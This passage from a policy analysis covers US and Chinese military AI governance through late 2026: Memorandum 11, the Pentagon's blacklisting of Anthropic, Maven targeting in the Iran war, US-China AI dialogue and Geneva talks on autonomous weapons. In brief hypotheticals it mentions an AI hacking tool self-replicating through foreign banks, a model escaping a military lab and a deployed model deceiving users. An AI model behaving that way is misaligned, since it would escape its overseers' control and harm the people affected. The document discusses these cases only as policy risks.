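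Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry, who led China's delegation, called instead for weapons to remain always under human control and for rules based on broad consensus, with a role for the UN. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the ministry's account. As worded, Li's position on human control is stricter than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". But Li also said that China would keep adding AI to its armed forces, in line with its security needs.

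The same article summarises a more detailed explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run *Beijing Daily*. Jin thought China found the principles vague and feared they would lock in Western militaries' lead while its own military was catching up. Jin also thought the United States wanted to protect its lead and avoid binding rules. The point about binding rules cannot be right as stated, because the declaration was not binding, which Jin gave as one reason neither country saw much value in signing. These are a journalist's guesses about both governments, and those about the United States are hardly neutral.

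Jin's point about secrecy applies equally to the United States and China. Military AI is so secret that neither could check whether the other was keeping its promises, and a declaration without inspections does not change that. This may be why so little was lost through the refusals to sign, since signatures would have given Beijing almost no information about what the Pentagon was doing, or Washington about the PLA.

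As of early 2026, the binding treaty on AI and the new UN bodies did not cover armed forces, and the documents written for armed forces were not binding. General international law still applied to military uses of AI, and governments later agreed to draft rules on autonomous weapons without deciding whether those rules would be binding. But no international text on AI limited how capable a model an army could train or provided for outside inspection.

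## 2025 and 2026: the United States replaces its military AI safeguards

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but left National Security Memorandum 25 and its framework formally in force for another sixteen months. During that time, the Pentagon told its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models and blacklisted one that refused. In June 2026, a new memorandum repealed the 2024 safeguards. The main replacements were due in September, but none were publicly known by early December.

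### The 2025 orders and the January 2026 strategy

Three days after the revocation, a second order required officials to review what the government had done under Biden's order and to rewrite the budget office's guidance on AI. The resulting Memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 kept several of the old civilian rules. Agencies must still test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to contest decisions. But like its predecessor, M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. A July 2025 order against ideological bias in the government's language models also directed the budget office to make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate.

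In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The strategy encouraged "becoming an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news site NOTUS. It argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned models, which do not always behave as their users intend. It also set up an internal board that could waive any requirement not imposed by statute. Hegseth also directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

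An "any lawful use" clause limits the Pentagon less than it seems to. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the main rules on them are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. Surveillance law is much more developed, but it has let agencies buy commercial data about Americans that they would need a warrant to collect themselves. A company that accepts the clause therefore partly accepts whatever policy the Pentagon adopts later.

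### The dispute with Anthropic

The American military began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

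The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a supply-chain risk. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Congress had written these powers mainly to guard against foreign sabotage. According to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, the government had never before publicly applied the designation to an American company.

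Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement. On surveillance, he was concerned that AI could combine scattered records, many of them legal to buy, into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

The government's case was mostly about who should decide how the military uses Claude. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said control of military operations belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government. Yet the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

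In a statement quoted by NOTUS, the Pentagon said that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. It added that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive in fact allows weapons that select and attack targets with no further human intervention.

Blanche's principle is reasonable, because few people would want a supplier to have a veto over how an elected government fights a war. But it justifies buying from another supplier, and doesn't explain why an unwelcome contract term makes a product a security risk. If the Pentagon really had no plans for the two uses, accepting the prohibitions would have changed little for it beyond setting a precedent, which is probably what both sides cared about most.

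### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company sued in two courts. In March a federal court in California suspended one designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's directives. *DOW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a guide to the case by the law firm A&O Shearman, explained that the order did not affect the other designation and that some duties for contractors remained in force.

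In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The conflict was the war with Iran, which had begun on 28 February.

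The California court gave its full ruling in August, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The judge held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The judge also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, because officials had discussed using the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, and had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after blacklisting it.

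On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that the continued use of Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by the statute. A court had struck down a parallel designation, but the two rulings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different designations. After the September ruling, the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its information systems, including those that contractors run for it.

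For roughly two years, a contract ruled out two military and intelligence uses of AI that the government's own rules at least partly allowed. The limit applied only to Anthropic's customers, and the Pentagon could avoid it by switching suppliers.

It did so in May 2026, when it announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a June 2026 fact sheet, called this a historic step. Having eight suppliers makes the military less dependent on any one of them. It also leaves a company that objects to some use with much less bargaining power than Anthropic had in its unsuccessful dispute in February.

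### Memorandum 11, clause by clause

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, replaced Biden's separate rules for national-security AI. Section 3(f) rescinds Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which removed the 2024 framework, including its nine prohibited uses, list of high-impact uses, inventories and yearly count of waivers. The repeal took effect immediately, but the replacement policy was due 90 days later. In the meantime, the Pentagon still had its 2023 weapons directive, and every agency was still subject to ordinary law.

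Memorandum 11 does not mention nuclear weapons, so the public text no longer includes the 2024 rule on keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, a loss that matters particularly for arms control. The military may well keep the rule as policy, or the classified annex may restate it.

Section 2 of the memorandum requires agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay". Their AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much of any particular decision a person has to make. The same section forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban is weak because it covers only what was already forbidden, as did several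 of Biden's prohibitions.

Under the memorandum, agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source models. Section 2(b) lets them develop AI themselves where security or the mission makes that unsuitable. The memorandum does not limit how capable such a model may be.

Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The worry behind this is legitimate, since an air-defence unit should not lose its software over a contract dispute between its supplier and the government.

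The clause also takes away a safety mechanism. If a company discovers that a model has begun deceiving its users, it can withdraw the model from civilian customers the same day, but it would need permission to withdraw it from a military customer, and officials might refuse during a war. The memorandum doesn't specify whether training a model to refuse certain requests counts as a way to "prevent use". The agencies and their suppliers will presumably settle this in contracts, many of which won't be public.

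Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. It also applies to subcontractors. People usually describe the clause as aimed at companies that limit what the government may do with their models, and the timing supports that. Its wording could also cover a company whose models officials considered ideologically biased.

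Trump's memorandum lets an agency use a waiver to keep a non-compliant supplier for up to a year if it needs to, and the agency's head must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Under Biden's framework, officials could use waivers to skip safeguards.

Under Section 3(c), the Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office are to write a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems. It should be as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies, such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If the drafters follow the civilian rules closely, intelligence agencies could face requirements for tests, impact assessments and monitoring similar to those of 2024. But the drafters could also decide that hardly any of the civilian rules are appropriate for national security systems.

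A week later, the White House's next memorandum, NSPM-12, re-established the committee and named the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence, the budget office and the NSA as its four members. Three of them would write rules for their own systems. The attorney general and the commerce secretary may only recommend advisers. Every agency that owns or operates a national security system must obey the committee's directives. Each agency must also keep an annual inventory of these systems for the NSA director, who could use it to find systems that the rules had missed. But agencies only have to count the systems, not identify which ones use AI.

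**Secrecy and computing power.** Section 3(d) orders a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues"; Memorandum 25 also had one. The computing roadmap in section 4(b) is newer, and should include commissioning high-security AI computing facilities and building a test range for national security uses. The facilities are to support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", which could mean running models bought from companies, training new ones, or both. A government that had promised to restrain its civilian companies could move the work to facilities like these, so any agreement on frontier AI would have to account for them.

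| | Memorandum 25 and its framework (2024) | Memorandum 11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, including removing the human in the loop from nuclear decisions | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Checks before a risky use | Written assessment, realistic test, trained operators | Testing and security measures, with details left to later guidance |
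| Purpose of a waiver | To skip a safeguard, for a renewable year | To keep a non-compliant vendor, for no more than a year |
| Public information | Yearly totals of waivers, and any added categories that were not classified | No duty to publish uses or waivers |
| Companies' power over a deployed system | Left largely to contracts | No power to disable it, or to change it without approval |
| Autonomous weapons | The 2023 directive | A rewrite of the directive within 90 days, then a review every year |

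### What had appeared by December

The new weapons directive, the governance policy, the classified annex and the computing roadmap were due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Other items, including faster procurement and standard methods for testing AI, were due by 3 October.

No revised directive or governance policy had become public by early December. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the directive's update as pending in late July. The work may be late, since presidents' deadlines often slip, as Biden's had, or the agencies may have finished some of it without publishing it. Outsiders cannot tell which. Congress should be better placed to know, at least on weapons, because the Pentagon has to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive.

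In October the NSA (2026) joined civilian agencies in advising organisations on how to prepare for and manage AI-related incidents. This guidance may have grown out of the memorandum's orders on AI security, but it is meant for organisations in general and does not fill the gap the framework left.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says the new directive could radically change the American approach to AI in war. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what would offset the risks if the rewrite sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

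Some specialists wanted different changes. The Just Security article argued for tighter definitions, because people use "autonomous weapon" for several different things and may deploy one carelessly as a result. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed treating targeting software itself as a weapon system. This would close a gap in the 2023 directive, which normally requires senior review for a missile that chooses its own target but not for a program that chooses a thousand targets and offers them to a human operator.

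The Pentagon began reorganising before the new rules were in place. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo under which the Pentagon plans to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and have the command operating by October 2027. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

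Congress could still write some of the safeguards into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would codify the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 and partly define its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene or stop it, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. The bill would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

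The Senate draft prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This would be more durable than Biden's rule because a later president could not repeal it alone, but it is narrower because Biden's rule also covered actions critical to informing the decision. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The same draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

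### Is it a repeal or a continuation?

The White House argued that Biden's memorandum had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left soldiers dependent on a single vendor. The second complaint has some basis, whoever caused the dependence. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests it had come to rely on the model a good deal. The fact sheet also presents accountability as central to the new policy, with responsibility running from voters through the president to commanders.

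The memorandum had some support outside the administration. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, published by an advocacy group, Rocco welcomed its plans to update military AI policy and recruit technical talent.

The privacy organisation EPIC objected that the memorandum says agencies should respect rights but gives them little guidance on how to do so. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 2024 framework's prohibitions and minimum practices. EPIC also criticised the references to "American citizens", since many constitutional and privacy protections also cover non-citizens in the United States. The memorandum cannot remove those protections, but an official who reads only the memorandum might not realise they exist.

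Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, were more divided. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, called the memorandum "neither deregulation nor acceleration". Nguyen read it as the response of a government that needs a way to trust technology it depends on but did not build. Testing would move from a civilian standards body into the national security agencies, and would be enforced through contracts. But Nguyen thought the memorandum had not settled who decides what counts as lawful use, and wanted Congress to settle that question.

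Michael Horowitz, whose office had overseen the 2023 weapons directive, saw "more continuity than change". He thought that updating the directive was common sense and that the emphasis on human accountability matched Biden's policy. He questioned whether this administration would carry the policy out, given how little it had accepted limits on presidential power.

Horowitz is mostly right about the stated principles, but EPIC has the better argument about procedure. The memorandum orders agencies to "accelerate" and repeals the most detailed rules they had, so it is hard to call it "neither deregulation nor acceleration." A new governance policy could restore much of what was repealed. Until one is published, commanders are accountable for meeting standards that outsiders can't read.

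### Testing companies' models before release

In early June 2026 Trump also signed an executive order under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that no licence is required. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of a model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the result was effectively a licensing system.

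The order applies to models that companies intend to release. Like the EU's AI Act, it does not cover models that an agency trains and keeps in-house. Officials can therefore examine a company's model before its release, but no outside body has a matching right to examine the NSA's models.

Even the civilian process is mostly secret. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, that many of its details remained confidential, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Some of this secrecy is defensible, because publishing a test of whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon could itself help someone build one. But the secrecy also makes it hard for a foreign government to judge how strictly Washington treats its own companies, let alone its military.

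Civilian and security oversight of AI have also become less separate at the top of government. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October. A task force under Clayton had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report should be due in early 2027. Clayton is better placed than any civilian regulator to bring intelligence agencies under a common rule, but he may have less reason to want one.

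### The Maven system in the Iran war

The war with Iran gives one example of what outsiders can learn about an exempt system. Maven, Palantir's targeting software, combines intelligence and helps officers choose what to strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab.

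Nobody has publicly established what part AI played in that strike. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Both accounts could be partly true, since software can work as designed and still pass on an outdated record that lists a school as a military building. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

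Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time, although Trump had told agencies to stop using it the day before the war began. In June, according to The Next Web, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. If the head of the company that made the model could not find out, a foreign inspector could not learn it from published documents.

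Outsiders could still learn a fair amount from journalists and witnesses who documented the deaths, officials who leaked criticisms, and companies that answered questions about their products. But the evidence that would settle the dispute remains hidden: what the system recommended, what the officer saw on the screen, and how long anyone spent checking the recommendation. The Senate committee's draft would require autonomous systems to keep some of these records, but it would not require the Pentagon to publish them.

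The 2024 framework, with its rules on casualty estimates and high-impact uses, was still formally in force when the war began. The Pentagon may have followed those rules for Maven, or it may have stopped paying attention to a memorandum that the new administration plainly disliked. Outsiders could not use the framework's inventories to find out, because they were unpublished.

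## 2023 to December 2026: negotiating restraint while the exemptions stand

In November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI. Press reports beforehand had predicted that they would go further and pledge to keep AI out of armed drones and the control of nuclear warheads. Three years later, the two governments have one confirmed statement that covers their armed forces, which concerns the use of nuclear weapons, and possibly a second about military decisions in general. Neither is a treaty or provides for inspectors. The more detailed proposals for slowing frontier AI have come from inside American AI companies and from members of Congress, and they mostly concern companies.

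### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, the American officials came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from its foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the internet regulator. The ministry listed no one from the Pentagon or China's Central Military Commission.

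The gap was probably more serious on the Chinese side. The National Security Council coordinates American defence and intelligence policy, so its officials could carry a proposal to the Pentagon. None of the Chinese ministries could speak for the PLA, though the Party office could have taken a message to Xi. The gap hardly mattered, because the talks produced no commitments. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI while the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and no second round followed.

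On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the Geneva talks for this agreement. The connection is hard to prove, since the talks ended without an agreed text.

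The Lima statement covers the nuclear forces of both countries without exemptions. It is easy to keep, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine that could launch missiles on its own. The statement concerns only the decision to use the weapons, so either side could let AI filter the radar data, judge whether an attack was under way and draft the president's options. Biden's framework for American agencies, published three weeks earlier, also covered actions critical to informing the decision.

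Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University scholar whose views the newsletter summarises, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He would rather the two governments agree on "red lines" and more detailed ways of assessing the risks, then bring in Britain, France and Russia. That would make the Lima statement more useful but harder to check, because inspectors would need to see how warning data reaches decision-makers, which is among the most closely guarded secrets.

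Trump's repeal of the framework in June 2026 did not affect the Lima statement, because the statement was not a US regulation. It is less clear whether Trump feels bound by a statement Biden made.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and afterwards China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said talks might start within four to eight weeks. He said they would aim to keep powerful models from "non-state actors", the newsletter reported. That aim would not limit either military, because both countries could agree to keep dangerous models from terrorists while still building their own.

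The talks started about four months after the summit, as an item in a trade negotiation. On 20 September He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence at the end and names no defence or intelligence official. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

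China's foreign ministry, which had co-chaired the 2024 talks, no longer seemed to be in charge. On 24 September a reporter asked whether China had agreed to the emergency hotline that Bessent had described. The ministry's spokesman pointed to the published statements on the trade talks and suggested asking the responsible department, 钛媒体 reported. On 8 October Bloomberg asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Another spokesperson also referred those questions to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site.

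The two governments announced the terms at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The Chinese version keeps the older name. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts, which differ little in substance. Both describe a forum to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. The next exchange was expected "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

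Neither passage mentions armed forces, so both leave more room for military AI than the UN resolutions of 2024, which covered only non-military AI. But a forum for exchanging views does not restrain anybody, so states have not yet given up anything by leaving the military unmentioned.

### Would a military incident count?

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China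 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The AI channel has a weaker connection to weapons than the Cold War "red telephone" to which some people have compared it. The treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for the economy negotiated the channel. The Cold War arrangements dealt with weapons from the start. The American end of the 1963 hotline was in the Pentagon, and a 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

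If an American intelligence agency lost control of an AI hacking tool and it began copying itself through Chinese banks, Beijing might well take this for an attack. A prompt warning would help a great deal, but Washington would have to admit that the tool existed and disclose where it had been. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, has warned that each side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The risk is greatest with military and intelligence systems, so a channel that covered only companies would miss the incidents most likely to start a crisis.

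The fullest Chinese description of the planned agenda is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It lists three directions. The governments would first discuss how to classify AI risks and what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The third direction is to place AI governance in a broader framework that includes more countries. The first two would be progress, especially a penalty for failing to report. The article lists no item on military systems, although a definition of "loss of control" broad enough to be useful would cover a model that escaped from a military laboratory.

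It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November a photo caption in Caixin (财新网) still described the next dialogue as due that month. In the accompanying article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That subject suits talks about companies, but a military laboratory that never releases its model would have no obligations under such a rule, just as it has none under the EU's AI Act.

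**The two militaries talk separately.** In September the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Officers from both sides met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman, quoted by 新华网, said they had discussed how to carry out the leaders' understandings and avoid misjudgments, but did not mention AI. The working group would be the obvious place to discuss an AI system that fires by mistake, and the September texts do not prevent the two governments from using it for that.

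US intelligence officials may already have some influence over the AI dialogue, because Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also holds the White House's AI portfolio. But neither government has publicly named a defence or intelligence body as a participant.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and called this one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, quotes Bessent but cites no written agreement.

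Bessent gave two versions of what the presidents had agreed. In the first, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous for major military actions. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A strict reading of the first version would forbid ships' guns from detecting and shooting down incoming missiles without waiting for an operator, which some can already do. The second version would allow a general to order an offensive and let machines choose every target in it.

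The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents the sentence as Xi's view, not as something Trump had accepted.

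Bessent did not necessarily make it up. In September China's defence ministry, responding to a question about the American military's use of AI, said that humans should direct military applications and that weapons should always stay under human control, according to 新浪财经, the financial news service of the Chinese portal Sina. So China had already taken the position that Bessent attributed to Xi. Official summaries also leave out some things that presidents agree to in conversation. Most likely, Trump and Xi exchanged general remarks about human control, and Bessent made them sound more precise than they were.

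If Xi did agree, the PLA's separate position in Chinese law would not be an obstacle, because Xi can order the PLA to write a rule as chairman of the Central Military Commission. The corresponding American step would be to add a sentence to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which was already overdue for a rewrite. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

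A nuclear launch would count as a major military operation under any interpretation, so the understanding Bessent described would at least renew the Lima promise under Trump. It would not limit how capable a model either military could train. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

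### Geneva again: rules for autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts especially harmful or indiscriminate weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, a November 2026 article in The Science Diplomat, reported that governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

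A text from this process would cover armed forces, since the convention regulates them. The United States, China and Russia are all members. But members decide by consensus, so any of the three can block a text or weaken it until it no longer interferes with that country's plans.

The definition of an autonomous weapon may matter more than whether the rules are legally binding. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, China proposed a much narrower definition than the Pentagon's. China's covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expected. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon. If the experts adopted a similar definition, governments could sign a binding ban and keep all their existing programs.

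The convention has produced a useful ban before. A 1995 protocol prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already marketing such a weapon, but armies never adopted them widely, and China, Russia and the United States all joined the protocol. It has no inspectors, but an army that breaks it leaves victims with recognisable injuries. A drone strike looks the same from the ground whether a person or a program picked the target, so a similar protocol on autonomous weapons would be much harder to enforce without access to the attacker's records.

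Any such rules would concern weapons that select and attack targets, so they would probably not cover the frontier AI programs that worry people most, such as an intelligence agency's hacking model or a defence ministry's large training run. Those programs would need a separate agreement.

### The Paris Call

Twelve days earlier, on 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's November 2026 report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

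France could sign this voluntary declaration without changing anything in its defence ministry. President Emmanuel Macron's government could decide that outside testing of a classified military model was not appropriate, and nobody would be able to challenge that decision. France fought hard to keep defence out of the EU's AI Act, so it is unlikely to have meant the declaration to open its military models to outsiders.

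The companies' signatures may not cover military uses, even though OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold models to armed forces or intelligence agencies, because a company can only promise to share what the law allows. If a model failed dangerously on a classified American network, its maker might not learn of it, and employees who did could be prosecuted for telling the French government.

### Slowing the companies down

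Three proposals from the second half of 2026 come closer to a restraint commitment, because they would slow the development of the most capable models.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter isn't binding, but its request is broad enough to be relevant to militaries, since a method for detecting a large training run from outside could work on a government data centre as well as a commercial one. However, the signatories can't commit the NSA or the Pentagon to anything, and an international effort would have to persuade those agencies to let others use the tools on them.

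Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed legislation that would require frontier labs to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. It would also let the government block a risky training run. After training a much stronger model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage.

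Amodei's plan would make the government the regulator of the labs but would not by itself make it regulate its own agencies. If the NSA trained a frontier model, the officials able to decide whether the 60-day wait applied to it would have an interest in the decision. The plan also concerns American law, so a Chinese lab, civilian or military, would be bound only if Beijing adopted something similar.

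By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in the newsletter Transformer, explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

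### Three places to train a model

How far these bills would reach into military work depends a good deal on who trains the model and where.

All three bills could apply to a model that a company trains in its own data centre and sells commercially, whoever buys it. Most military AI in the United States depends on models of this kind, because Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models where they can. A bill that delayed a company's next model would therefore also delay the Pentagon's use of it. As long as companies stay well ahead of government laboratories, limits on them will also limit the military to some extent, and the same is probably true in China.

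The reach of both acts is less certain if the company trains a model for one classified customer. The MONITOR Act's requirement takes effect at release, and giving a model to an intelligence agency may not count as a release. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have a better chance of seeing the model because they would already be working inside the company. They would still need security clearances, and the agency paying for the work would probably want a say in whether they got access.

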